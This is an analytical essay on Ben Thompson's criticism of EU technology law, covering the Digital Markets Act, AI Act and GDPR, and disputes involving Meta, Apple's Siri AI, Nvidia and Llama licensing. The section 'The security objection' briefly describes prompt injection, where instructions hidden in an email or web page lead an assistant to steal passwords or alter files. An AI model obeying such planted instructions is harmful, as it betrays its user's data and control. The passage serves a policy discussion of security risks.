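# Ben Thompson's critique of European AI regulation

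## Ben Thompson, the European laws and where he draws the line

Ben Thompson is an American analyst who writes Stratechery, a newsletter about the strategy and business models of technology companies. His readers mostly work in the industry or invest in it, and its executives give him interviews. In late 2026 he published interviews with the heads of Amazon's cloud division, Roblox and Intuit. His long articles are free, but the interviews and shorter updates are for paying subscribers, and everyone else sees only a summary of a sentence or two. Much of what Thompson has written about the European Union (EU) since 2024 is in those paid updates, so on some questions only one sentence of his position is public. The fullest free statement of his view is *The E.U. Goes Too Far*, which Stratechery published on 8 July 2024.

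Thompson argues there that EU technology law has begun to deprive Europeans of new products and will keep new companies out of Europe. His complaints, then and since, concern three laws with quite different purposes.

### The three laws

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is competition law for the largest digital platforms. Ordinary competition law lets an authority punish a company that has abused its market power, whereas the DMA sets duties in advance. These apply to any company that the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates as a gatekeeper because one of its services is an important gateway between businesses and their customers. The Commission named the first six (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) in September 2023, and they have had to comply since March 2024. Munch (2025), in *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*,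 reports that Facebook Marketplace lost its designation in April 2025 because it had fewer than 10,000 business users.

Under the DMA, interoperability means that a gatekeeper must give rivals' products the same access to its platform that its own products have. Article 5(2) bars a gatekeeper from combining a user's personal data across services without consent, and users who refuse must still get a less personalised but equivalent service. Article 5(4) lets app developers "steer" customers, free of charge, to offers outside the gatekeeper's store. Article 6(4) requires a gatekeeper to allow apps and app stores from other suppliers. A breach can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and up to 20% if repeated, according to SCL's *European Commission says Meta’s “pay or consent” model breaches Digital Markets Act*.

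The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, regulates uses of artificial intelligence according to risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and imposes heavy testing, documentation and human oversight duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Most other software faces few or no obligations. Companies that make general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Transparency rules require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and generated content to carry a machine-readable mark. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the general-purpose duties in August 2025. Most of the rest, including the transparency rules, was originally due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed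 the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would delay the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, applies to almost any organisation, large or small, that handles personal data. The organisation needs one of six legal grounds to use that data. The best known is consent, which a person must give freely, for a specific purpose and with enough information. A company can instead rely on a contract with the person, or on its own "legitimate interests" where the person's rights do not outweigh them. The other grounds are a legal obligation, someone's vital interests and a public task. Article 5(2) of the DMA uses the GDPR's standard of consent, so an argument about advertising can involve both laws even when the fine comes under the DMA alone.

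### Regulating a market and taking property

Thompson accepts that the EU has the right to make rules he dislikes. He considers the consent pop-ups on European websites merely "annoying", though hardly anyone reads them and he thinks the American market dealt with excessive data collection better, because sites there handed the job to a few large companies that were good at it. But he rejects a regulator "dictating business models or forcing a company to provide services for free", which he calls theft.

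The idea goes back to the European Commission's 2017 decision against Google Shopping, a set of product listings that Google placed among its search results. Thompson agreed that Google had a monopoly in search. But the listings were advertisements, and he concluded that the Commission had started to decide how a company may earn money from a product its users prefer. He also compares the Commission to newspaper publishers. He considers it foolish that Belgian publishers sued Google to get out of its news listings, which they could have left at any time, and then hurried back when their traffic collapsed. German publishers wanted to stay in the listings and collect 11% of the revenue from the pages concerned, which he considers thieving. He thinks the Commission resembles the German publishers when it wants a product to remain in Europe on terms its owner would never have chosen.

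Thompson argues that Apple and Meta would find it hard to leave Europe because they have already built the services and won the users, and because Meta's networks would get worse for everyone else without Europeans. A regulator can therefore demand a great deal before an established company leaves. He sees this as taking advantage of the company's loyalty to its users. It is also why he predicts that Europe will get fewer new features and fewer new entrants.

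Thompson's line is less sharp than the word "theft" suggests. Any duty to open a platform makes the owner share something it built, and he supports some such duties. His examples suggest a narrower test based on whether the owner may still charge for what it built.

### Meta's "pay or consent" offer

From November 2023, Meta let European users of Facebook and Instagram either agree to have their personal data combined for personalised advertising or pay a monthly subscription to see no ads. In July 2024 the Commission took the preliminary view that this breached Article 5(2). Thompson conceded that the EU could insist on an alternative to personalised ads, but Meta had supplied one, and charging users seemed to him the fairest alternative possible. He cited an estimate by Eric Seufert, a digital advertising analyst, that replacing personalised ads with subscriptions would cost Meta 60% of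 its EU revenue, and he expected wholly unpersonalised ads to cost it far more.

The Commission confirmed its view in April 2025 and fined Meta €200 million for the period from March to November 2024. Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability*, a legal commentary, sets out the reasoning. Article 5(2) requires both a specific choice and valid consent. Meta failed on choice because neither option was an equivalent service that used less data, and that was enough to decide the case. The Commission added that consent was also not freely given under the GDPR, because Meta has too much power over its users and offered no free version to those who refused, so they had to pay.

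Thompson and the Commission used "equivalent" differently. He objected that a version without personalised ads could never be equivalent for Meta's business, while the Commission compared what each version gives the user. The Commission openly disregarded the cost to Meta. Barczentewicz notes in *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?* that it has said it is willing to ignore the economic pain that enforcement causes gatekeepers. This supports Thompson's description of the Commission's attitude, whether or not one accepts his name for it.

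Thompson also has some legal support. In an earlier GDPR case about Meta, the EU's highest court held that users who refuse tracking should have an equivalent alternative "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Fortune (2024) reported that Meta relied on that ruling in its reply to the Commission. Barczentewicz, in *A First Take on the European Commission’s DMA Decision Against Meta*, argues that nothing in Article 5(2) or the recital that explains it expressly requires the alternative to be free. In Daring Fireball's *European Commission Fines Apple €500M and Meta €200M*, John Gruber recalled that Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, said in 2018 that she would like to be able to pay for Facebook and use it without tracking. The weakness of this support is that the court was interpreting the GDPR, which binds everyone, while the DMA exists to hold gatekeepers to stricter rules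 than other companies, so a fee that is lawful for a newspaper could be unlawful for Facebook.

The outcome was milder than Thompson feared. Meta added a free version with less personalised ads in November 2024. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) complained that the option appeared late in the sequence of screens and was described in slanted wording. In December 2025 Meta committed to offering a plain choice between full personalisation and a more limited kind from January 2026, according to the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025). Meta therefore still shows ads to users who decline full personalisation, and still personalises some of them. But a subscription alone did not satisfy the Commission, and Meta had to provide a free version that earns it less. Of Thompson's three examples, this one comes closest to his definition.

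### Nvidia and CUDA

The French competition authority is handling the Nvidia case, which does not arise under any of the three EU laws. Its investigators raided the chipmaker's offices in September 2023. In mid-2024 the authority published a study of competition in generative AI, in which it warned of the industry's dependence on CUDA, the software developers use to program Nvidia's chips, and of Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Reuters then reported that charges were coming.

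Thompson based his article on that report. Nvidia had spent years on CUDA, often while investors punished it for doing so, and gave the software away to sell its chips. He argued that high prices now were the proper reward. He thought the "logical penalty" would be to separate CUDA from the chips, which he regarded as confiscation. The lighter penalty, he thought, would be a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

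Neither has happened. On 9 July 2026 the authority's chief investigator said only that the inquiry was close to its end, and staff had yet to decide whether to issue charges or close the case, according to Reuters' *French competition authority's Nvidia probe nearing end*. Even a formal charge would only begin another stage, which often lasts a year or more, and the authority may accept binding commitments instead of a penalty, as The Next Web's *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* explains. The case is weak evidence of how Europe treats property, because Thompson was objecting to a remedy that no official had proposed, and two years later there were still no charges.

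### Apple: steering, fees and the 2026 settlement

Thompson's sympathies are divided over Apple. For years the company stopped developers from telling customers inside an app that they could pay less on the developer's own website. Thompson had long urged Apple to let apps other than games offer their own payment pages, and when the Commission charged Apple over its rules on such messages in June 2024, he wrote, "I mostly blame Apple for not self-regulating". A few months earlier, he had observed that Apple behaved as if it owed developers nothing.

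Thompson defended Apple's Core Technology Fee. Once the DMA required Apple to let iPhone users install apps from outside the App Store, Apple could no longer count on its usual commission from those apps. It introduced a charge of €0.50 for each install beyond the first million in a year, as described in MacRumors' *Apple's Latest App Store Changes Satisfy EU, No More Fines Coming* (2025). The Commission opened an investigation under Article 6(4), which according to Pinsent Masons also covered the many steps users had to complete and the conditions Apple set for rival stores. Thompson interpreted the investigation as a demand for free use of iOS, the iPhone's operating system. He argued that because iOS is Apple's intellectual property, forbidding a charge would mean "basically nationalizing it". He added that Apple should probably waive the fee voluntarily for apps that avoid the App Store.

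However, Thompson conflated two Apple fees. The Commission passage he quoted came from the steering case and concerned Apple's fee on anything a customer bought within seven days of following a link out of an app. That case fell under Article 5(4), which says steering must be free of charge, though the Commission allowed Apple a fee for introducing a new customer. The Core Technology Fee fell under Article 6(4), which has no such wording about price.

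In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million solely for its restrictions on steering, which kept developers from telling customers about cheaper offers. It found that Apple had not shown these restrictions to be necessary and proportionate. The Commission issued only a preliminary finding on the Core Technology Fee, that terms including the fee gave developers little reason to leave the App Store. Apple protested that the EU was making it give its technology away. The fines against Apple and Meta were each only about 1.5% of the maximum under the DMA, which Reason's *European Commission Fines Apple and Meta $800 Million* puts at $39 billion for Apple and $16 billion for Meta.

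On 18 August 2026, Apple (2026) announced a single set of terms for the EU, in force from 1 October, which replaced the Core Technology Fee with a 5% commission.

| How the customer gets the app and pays | Standard commission | Reduced commission |
|---|---|---|
| App Store, Apple's payment system | 26% | 15% |
| App Store, another payment system in the app | 20% | 10% |
| App Store, link to the developer's website | 15% | 10% |
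| Another app store or the web | 5% | none |

The reduced rates go mainly to small developers and members of certain Apple programmes. Thompson broke the standard rates down by service in a paid update, which his podcast co-host Gruber quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple and European Commission Reach Agreement on App Payment Terms Under DMA* (2026). By his calculation, Apple charges 5% of an app's revenue for its basic software tools, 10% for distribution through the App Store, 5% for the tools for taking payment inside an app and 6% for handling the payment, or 26% in total. Thompson warned that the figures almost certainly resulted from bargaining. Still, Apple is now allowed to charge for apps that never pass through its store, and the nationalisation Thompson feared in 2024 has not happened.

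Critics think the Commission gave away too much. Epic Games, a games developer and long-standing opponent of Apple, points out that the law requires steering to be free of charge, while Apple now takes up to 15% of such sales. The Wolters Kluwer commentary objects on similar grounds and adds that developers who had already chosen Apple's earlier DMA terms will see the rate on Apple's own payment system rise from about 20% to 26%. It also criticizes the Commission for negotiating privately and not publishing a decision that third parties could challenge in court. Apple said the terms resolved its disagreements with the Commission. The Commission welcomed them, but a spokesperson said it was monitoring the changes and not considering further penalties "at this stage", according to The Star's *EU 'welcomes' Apple steps to comply with digital rules* (2026). Apple's appeal against the €500 million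 fine was still pending.

Thompson took the Commission's side. According to the public summary of his 19 August 2026 update, the EU deserves to be "satisfied with its work" and "it's ok it's late". On 15 July 2024, a week after accusing the EU of theft, he had also written that it "gets it right" on the iPhone's contactless-payment chip. Apple had settled a case under ordinary competition law by promising rival payment apps free access to the chip. Free access to Apple's own hardware is hard to reconcile with a rule against making companies provide services for nothing, and any reasons Thompson gave for the exception are in the subscribers' edition.

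## Apple's AI features and the Digital Markets Act

On 21 June 2024, Apple announced that EU users would not get three of its new features that year. The main one was Apple Intelligence, a set of AI tools that could summarise emails, create custom emojis and give access to ChatGPT. The others were iPhone Mirroring, which lets people use their iPhone from a Mac, and improvements to SharePlay Screen Sharing, which help people give remote technical support. Apple said the Digital Markets Act's interoperability rules could force it to "compromise the integrity of our products" and put users' privacy and data at risk, according to DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024).

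Apple did not say how the features would break the law, as Pixel Envy's *Apple Says It Will Prevent E.U. Users From Accessing Select New Features* pointed out. Thompson suggested that the interoperability rules might require iPhone Mirroring to work with Windows computers. He also read the data rules as forbidding a gatekeeper from passing its platform's data about a user to a new service of its own. Article 5(2) allows this if the user consents, so he overstated the second problem, but the first was a real uncertainty. John Gruber argued that no company facing fines of tens of billions of dollars should launch a feature unless it is certain the feature is legal, and that the Commission gives no such assurance in advance. The journalist Ian Betteridge answered that companies can discuss a product with the Commission before releasing it. The software developer Michael Tsai collected both views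 in *No Apple Intelligence or iPhone Mirroring in EU at Launch* (2024).

Some observers, including Meyer (2024) in *Apple's war with the EU heats up with new antitrust charges*, suspected that Apple made the announcement to gain leverage over the Commission. Apple Intelligence would work only in US English at first, so most Europeans would have had to wait anyway. Gruber thought spite was an unlikely motive, because Apple Intelligence was the biggest new feature of that year's iPhones and Apple stood to lose European sales.

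Margrethe Vestager said the announcement meant Apple would offer its AI only where it had no duty to allow competition. She took that as an admission that Apple knew this was "another way of disabling competition where they have a stronghold already". Thompson replied that this made no sense, because an iPhone without AI is a worse phone and withholding the feature therefore helps Apple's rivals. He thought Vestager should have been celebrating.

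Thompson meant competition between phones, whereas Vestager's "stronghold" was presumably the iPhone itself, on which other companies' assistants have to compete with Apple's. Those companies gained nothing when Apple withheld its AI, because Apple then had no new functions to share with them. Thompson's reply therefore depends on how readily Europeans would switch phones to get better AI.

### Thompson's cost argument

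Software is expensive to develop and maintain, but its marginal cost, the cost of serving one more user, is close to zero. A company that has built a product for Americans therefore gains by offering it to Europeans too, even if they bring in less money. Thompson compares this to the drug industry. Once a company has developed a medicine, each additional pill costs so little to make that selling it at a regulated price is still worthwhile, as long as another market, in practice the United States, pays for the research. Similarly, technology companies put up with European rules because one version of their software for the whole world was cheaper than two. Thompson believes the EU mistook their compliance for evidence of its own power.

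Thompson thinks the DMA changed the cost of serving Europe in two ways. Its fines are a share of worldwide revenue, so a company could lose more in a year than it earns in the EU. A first fine can reach 10% of that revenue, while Thompson puts the EU's share at 7% for Apple and 10% for Meta. He treats the chance of such a fine as an ongoing cost of serving Europe. Apple also had to build a separate version of iOS for the EU. One more European user still costs Apple nothing, but serving the EU now takes engineering time and makes the software more complicated.

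Thompson did not calculate how likely a fine would have to be before Apple's EU business stopped being profitable. Suppose Apple's yearly revenue is 100 worldwide and 7 in the EU, and the maximum fine is 10. A 70% yearly chance of the maximum fine gives an expected fine of 7, which equals Apple's EU revenue. But Apple would care more about its profit. At a 30% margin, it makes 2.1 in the EU, and a 21% yearly chance of the maximum fine is enough to cancel that profit.

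The answer depends heavily on the 7% figure for the EU's share of Apple's revenue. Gruber uses the same figure but calls it an estimate, and Meyer puts Europe at more than a quarter of Apple's revenue. The EU's share must be smaller than Europe's, but it could be well above 7%. The table also includes a 25% share as a high case, and the 20% ceiling on fines for repeated breaches.

| EU share of revenue | Maximum fine | Yearly chance that cancels EU revenue | Yearly chance that cancels EU profit |
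|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 70% | 21% |
| 7 | 20 | 35% | 10.5% |
| 25 | 10 | impossible | 75% |
| 25 | 20 | impossible | 37.5% |

The Commission actually fined Apple far less. The €500 million it demanded in April 2025, over Apple's limits on steering, was about 0.15% of the company's worldwide revenue. On the figures in the first row of the table, that is roughly 2% of a year's EU revenue, or 7% of a year's EU profit. Apple could pay such a fine every year and still do well in Europe. Apple also already runs some risk with the App Store, so the decision to release a new feature should depend on how much risk that feature adds. Fines can explain Apple's decision only if its managers feared one many times larger than any it has received.

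The engineering work required explains more of Apple's decision to withhold features from the EU. Apple says it has spent hundreds of thousands of hours on changes for the EU, and it can avoid further work by leaving out individual features. Thompson expected Apple to do this, and thought it would be foolish for the company to invest any more in software written only for the EU.

### What arrived in 2025 and what stayed out

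Apple Intelligence reached iPhones and iPads in the EU with iOS 18.4 at the end of March 2025, about five months after its American launch. The same update added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so the delay mainly affected Europeans who would have used it in English. EU Mac users had been able to try a test version since the previous autumn, because the Commission has not designated macOS as a gatekeeper service.

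Other features were still missing. Apple's *The Digital Markets Act’s impacts on EU users* (24 September 2025) listed iPhone Mirroring, live translation through AirPods earphones, and two Maps functions that remember a user's visited places and preferred routes. Apple said it had found no secure way to offer iPhone Mirroring on other companies' devices. It also said the Commission considered it illegal to release these features to Apple's customers before they worked with rival products. If so, even the features that Apple can make work with rival products will reach Europe late, because Apple must finish that work first.

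Apple also complained about other companies' requests under the DMA, including requests for the full content of users' notifications and the history of every Wi-Fi network they had joined. That history can reveal a visit to a hospital or a fertility clinic. Apple said the European Commission had not accepted privacy and security as valid reasons for refusing a request. The Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, however, says a gatekeeper may take measures to protect the integrity of its system if they are strictly necessary, proportionate and justified. On the day of its statement, Apple (2025) asked the EU to repeal the DMA.

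### Siri AI

The largest dispute began on 8 June 2026, when Apple presented Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant. Siri AI indexes the user's messages and other data to answer questions about them. Apple said it would not release Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU that autumn, and gave no later date. Apple Watch owners in the EU would not get it either, because the watch needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI. Owners of Macs and Apple's headset would get it.

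Article 6(7) of the DMA requires gatekeepers to provide free interoperability with the functions of their operating systems. Apple and the Commission disagree about what this means for an AI assistant. Apple says in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that the Commission wanted any rival assistant to be able to read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app, without the user continuously seeing and controlling what it did. The Commission says it asked for access equivalent to Siri's, subject to the user's consent.

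Apple proposed letting other companies' assistants use the same iPhone functions as Siri AI, but only through intermediary software called the "Trusted System Agent". Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU immediately and introduce the agent gradually over 18 months. The Commission refused. It regarded the plan as a request to be exempt from the law for at least 18 months, during which Apple could have entrenched itself in a new market before anyone else had equal access.

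The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that Apple alone had decided to withhold Siri AI from the EU, as PYMNTS reported. The DMA does not ban any product. The Washington Post's editorial board called this "technically true and wholly beside the point". Gruber quoted the editorial in Daring Fireball's *The Washington Post on the EU’s DMA Folly* and added that the law does forbid the Siri AI that Apple built. A comparison with the Mac supports Gruber and the editorial board. The GDPR and the AI Act apply to Siri AI on both European Macs and European iPhones, but the DMA's interoperability duty covers only the iPhone, which is where Apple is withholding Siri AI. The DMA is therefore the reason Siri AI is missing from European iPhones, although Apple still chose to withhold it rather than open it to rivals.

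Google's experience suggests that Apple had other choices. Google offers its assistant, Gemini, on Android phones in the EU under the same law. In January 2026 the Commission began to specify how Google must open the Android functions that Gemini uses to rival assistants. In April it published draft measures that would let a rival assistant, for example, send an email through the user's preferred app or order food. The Commission had earlier used this procedure to tell Apple how to open the iPhone to other companies' watches and headphones. A specification decision does not determine whether a company has broken the law, and carries no fine, although Gruber wrote that the Commission had already declared Android's AI noncompliant.

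Gruber is more convincing about Apple's incentives. He doubts that many iPhone owners will switch to Android over this, so leaving them with the old Siri hurts Apple's European customers but does Apple little harm. That undermines Thompson's answer to Vestager, which relied on rivals profiting from a weaker iPhone. It also undermines the hope that the DMA would have a Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules everywhere because one product is cheaper than two. Apple instead finds it worthwhile to switch features off for Europe alone.

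Thompson discussed Siri AI and the EU in a paid update in late June 2026. In their free weekly summary, Thompson and Sharp describe one of its arguments, that Apple's own policies may create the competition the EU hopes for. The argument resembles his reply to Vestager two years earlier, but only subscribers can read the reasoning behind it.

### The security objection

An assistant that can read everything and act in every app is dangerous if someone else gains control of it. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or a web page, and the assistant may follow them as if they came from its user. Apple says researchers have already shown that attackers can use AI systems in this way to steal passwords and photos or permanently alter files. Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, accused the Commission of asking for "a very risky experiment" on tens of millions of people.

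Windows is a precedent for compulsory access to an operating system. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike's software ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole computer. Microsoft said it could not close the kernel to other companies because of a 2009 understanding with the Commission, which gave makers of security software the same access to Windows as Microsoft's own products. Thompson's *Crashes and Competition* discussed the outage that month. The case shows that compulsory access can make an operating system less reliable. But the understanding required equal access, so Microsoft could have moved its own security products out of the kernel and offered all security software makers a safer form of access.

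The same question applies to the Trusted System Agent. If Siri AI also had to work through it, Apple would have a strong reason to make it good. Tsai, in *No Siri AI in EU* (2026), doubts that an intermediary works well when Apple does not depend on it, and thinks this one would limit rivals to what Apple's technology can do. He quotes Kyle Howells, who gives the example of asking an assistant to find the swimming place a friend recommended and give directions. An assistant that cannot search the user's messages itself has to rely on Apple's software to do it, so its own intelligence is of little use.

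Tsai's main complaint is that the agent did not yet exist. Apple wanted to release Siri AI immediately in return for a promise to build the agent later, and Tsai notes that Apple's own App Store does not approve apps on a developer's promise to follow the rules in future. Apple told reporters that it had given the Commission its plans and a technical proposal six months earlier. A Commission official told the Financial Times that Apple had described only a general concept, without details of how it would work. Apple has not published the proposal, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Joswiak also told the French site Numerama that no Apple engineers were currently working on a way to open Siri AI to competitors, which is hard to reconcile with Apple's promise to keep working on bringing Siri AI to Europe.

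The Mac strengthens the legal argument but weakens the security argument just as much. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* observes that Apple is releasing Siri AI on the Mac even though Macs place relatively few restrictions on other companies' software. Tsai adds that iPhone users can already install apps that read their email and calendars, and that those apps may contain AI. Siri AI may itself be vulnerable to hidden instructions. The danger Apple describes is real, but it comes from giving any assistant so much access, and Apple has not shown that its own assistant is safe enough to be the only one given that access.

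### Since July 2026

On 30 June 2026, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, held a video call about Siri AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* that the product remained blocked. According to Lefebvre (2026) in *Siri AI en Europe*, there was still no timetable on 18 August, when Apple announced its new App Store terms.

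In October Apple introduced HomeView, a home tablet with a speaker, and said it would not sell it in the EU. The device relies on Siri AI. AppleInsider's *Europe's clashing with Apple means no HomeView for the EU* (2026) called this the first time Apple's dispute with the EU had kept one of its devices out of Europe. But Apple had softened its tone. In June it had accused the Commission of refusing to engage constructively. Schwuchow's *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* (2026) noted that Apple now said, in a footnote to the HomeView announcement, that it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward.

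Siri AI had still not arrived on European iPhones by 2 November 2026. According to mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), the journalist Malte Kirchner heard at an Apple event that the outlook was more optimistic than the footnote suggested. The site guesses that Siri AI will come to the EU in spring 2027 with iOS 27.5. It also suspects that Apple has not finished the product and is using the EU as an excuse, since the test version lacks many languages, including German. If Siri AI reaches the EU at the same time as German support is added, many Europeans will have waited no longer than they would have without the DMA, much as happened with Apple Intelligence.

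## Meta's withheld models and the claim that early rules protect incumbents

Apple was already established in Europe when it began withholding features. Thompson also predicts that new companies will not enter the European market at all, which would leave established ones without challengers. He had already made most of this argument in *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, a November 2023 Stratechery article about American policy.

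### Rules before invention

Thompson begins his objection to President Biden's newly signed executive order on AI with the history of phones. In 2019 Bill Gates blamed the US government's antitrust case for Microsoft's failure in smartphones. Thompson considers this nonsense, because Microsoft's first pocket operating system came out in 2000, eight years before the first Android phone. He thinks Gates failed because he thought he already knew that a phone would be a small companion to a Windows PC. When an interviewer asked Steve Jobs in 2007 what phones would mainly do in five years, Jobs said he didn't know, and that five years earlier he would not have expected maps on one.

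Thompson thinks governments should be as humble as Jobs. People keep finding unforeseen uses for a technology, so officials who write rules in advance have to guess at both the harms and the benefits. He accepts a role for oversight but compares it to editing, which can only start once there is something to edit. The order listed bomb-making instructions among AI's dangers, though he said anyone could already find them online, and it barely mentioned what AI might be good for. He endorsed the view of Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Windows, that a technology with hardly any products on the market has not yet caused any problems in that market for governments to regulate.

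Thompson's premise is that regulation protects incumbents, since a large company can pay for lawyers and testing out of existing revenue, while a newcomer has to pay before it has sold anything. He said President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI limited the size of models unless a company was "registered and approved", which would suit big firms. That overstated the order, which required developers to report very large training runs and their safety tests to the government but not to get permission. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before anyone could learn whether it would keep newcomers out.

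Thompson then looked at who had been warning about AI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Thompson counted 81 signatories from Google, 30 from OpenAI, 15 from Anthropic and seven from Microsoft, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta had only two, both junior employees, and Apple and Amazon had none. He concluded that the early winners in AI were the most eager for Washington to worry about it. Meta's near-absence fitted this pattern because the company was giving its models away and hoped to profit from what other people built with them.

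Thompson himself calls this analysis "ultra-cynical", and it proves less than he wants. The leading AI companies employed many of the people who knew most about AI, so they would probably have supplied the most signatures even if every signatory was sincere. He explains OpenAI's signatures by its lead and Google's by its slowness in releasing products, which gave it a reason to urge caution on everyone else. A theory that accounts for both leaders and laggards is hard to refute. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, also signed, though neither was selling a rival chatbot. Even if the companies had bad motives, that would not show that the rules would have had the effect they supposedly wanted.

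### The extension to Europe

Eight months later, Thompson applied the argument to Europe in *The E.U. Goes Too Far*. Unlike Apple or Meta, a new company has no European users to lose, so it has little reason to enter Europe once the cost of serving users there goes up. He concluded that this, "more than anything", is why Apple, Meta and the other giants would face no competition, even as the EU forced them to make their products worse.

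This reasoning has a gap. The rising costs Thompson describes come mainly from the DMA, whose obligations fall on gatekeepers, not start-ups. A start-up might even benefit, since the law gives it access to the iPhone.

The GDPR is a better candidate, because it applies to small companies too. Its maximum fine is 4% of annual worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. The €20 million limit applies to companies with revenue below €500 million, so a company with revenue of €10 million could be fined twice its annual revenue. Regulators have to keep fines proportionate, so a small company is unlikely to receive the maximum, but its potential fine is far larger relative to its size than Meta's.

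### Why Meta withheld its models

On 17 July 2024, nine days after Thompson's essay, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models in the EU. Llama is Meta's family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and build on under Meta's licence. Multimodal models work with images, sound or video as well as text. Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), it objected to the GDPR, not the AI Act. The DMA was not at issue either.

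Meta wanted to train its models on what Europeans had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. It announced the plan in May 2024, sent more than two billion notifications explaining how to opt out, and intended to start in June. Meta said it had briefed regulators months earlier and addressed the little feedback it received. In June it had to pause the training, and about two weeks later data-protection authorities from across the region sent it dozens of questions. An opt-out is lawful only if Meta can rely on its legitimate interests as the legal basis for training. If it needs consent, users have to opt in, and the data would come from far fewer people.

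Meta planned to release the models in Britain, which has almost the same data-protection law as the EU. A Meta representative told Axios that EU regulators were taking much longer than others to interpret existing law. That complaint is about slow and uncertain enforcement, while Thompson's is about precautionary rules. Lawmakers wrote the GDPR in response to years of data collection, and it applies to AI training because it covers nearly every use of personal data.

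Thompson has not commented publicly on Meta's decision, judging by his free articles and summaries. The titles and summaries in his 2024 list of posts about the EU do not mention it. If he discussed it, he most likely did so in a July 2024 update that only subscribers can read. The notes to an episode of his podcast Sharp Tech list that update under a title that includes "Llama 3.1" and "Europe, and Tech Innovation".

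Still, his article on Gates usefully advises readers to look carefully at the motives of anyone explaining their own decisions. Meta had reasons to pressure regulators, and it said that Google and OpenAI were already training on European data. The training dispute also does not fully explain what Meta withheld. The dispute covered written posts as well as pictures, yet Meta released the text-only Llama 3.1 in the EU that same month, as *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* notes.

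### The licence terms

The restriction first took effect with Llama 3.2 in September 2024. European visitors to the model pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, saw a message that Meta had blocked downloads in the EU, according to Durner in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*. The policy attached to the licence withheld the rights to the multimodal models from any person domiciled in the EU and any company with its principal place of business there. The same clause made no practical difference for Llama 3.3 because that model was text-only, as Meta's staff told a developer, ptrdvn, in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?* Meta kept the clause for Llama 4 in April 2025, and because those models were all multimodal, it excluded European developers from the whole family.

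The clause has a large exception. Europeans may use a finished product that contains the models, and a company based outside the EU may sell them one, as Meta explains in its answers to developers. An American start-up can therefore sell Parisians an app built on Llama 4 that a Parisian start-up would not be allowed to build. The restriction makes more sense as a way for Meta to limit its legal exposure, or to put pressure on European governments, than as a way to protect Europeans' privacy, since the model was trained on the same data whoever builds the app.

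Thompson's prediction about newcomers comes closest to describing this case, because the companies that lost out were small European ones. But Meta wrote the clause that excluded them, and no EU law required it to treat a French developer worse than an American one. The developers also had alternatives. The French AI company Mistral released Pixtral, an open-weight model that could read images, in the same month as Llama 3.2.

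Meta has since brought much of its AI to Europe. Its assistant, Meta AI, arrived in March 2025, at first only for text conversations. That spring Meta also began letting European owners of its Ray-Ban glasses ask the assistant about what they were looking at, although European developers were still barred from using Meta's multimodal models. In May 2025 the Irish regulator let the training on public posts go ahead after Meta improved its notices and objection form, and a German court refused to stop it. The training had been delayed by about eleven months.

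### Meta's refusal of the code of practice

Meta's next dispute came under the AI Act. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for makers of general-purpose models, with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have the same legal duties but must prove compliance another way. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on 18 July that Meta would not sign. He said the code created legal uncertainties, went far beyond the Act, and would hold back European companies wanting to build on the most advanced models.

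OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed. This resembles Thompson's count of signatures from 2023, in which the leading model developers accepted rules and Meta resisted them. But Mistral, the kind of smaller challenger that such rules are supposed to hurt, also signed, although its chief executive had joined other European business leaders earlier that month in asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. Meta is also an awkward example of a company hurt by rules that favour incumbents. It was a challenger in AI models, but it is the incumbent in social networks and had more money for compliance than Mistral or Anthropic.

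### The GDPR and market concentration

The GDPR has been in force long enough for researchers to measure its effects. On 19 September 2017, eight months before it took effect, Thompson told subscribers that it would strengthen the two biggest digital advertising companies. Stratechery's *The GDPR and Facebook and Google, Intelligent Tracking Prevention, Data Portability* argues that Google and Facebook show most of their advertising on their own sites, to people who already have a relationship with them, while smaller advertising networks follow people across other companies' sites and have no direct way to ask for consent. Thompson concluded that the law would be a nuisance for the two giants but "lethal for many of their competitors".

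He was also sceptical of the right to move one's data to another service. A Facebook user's most valuable data is their list of friends, and those friends have not agreed to its transfer. He thought it reasonable to protect the friends' data, but doing so would still make it harder to start a rival network.

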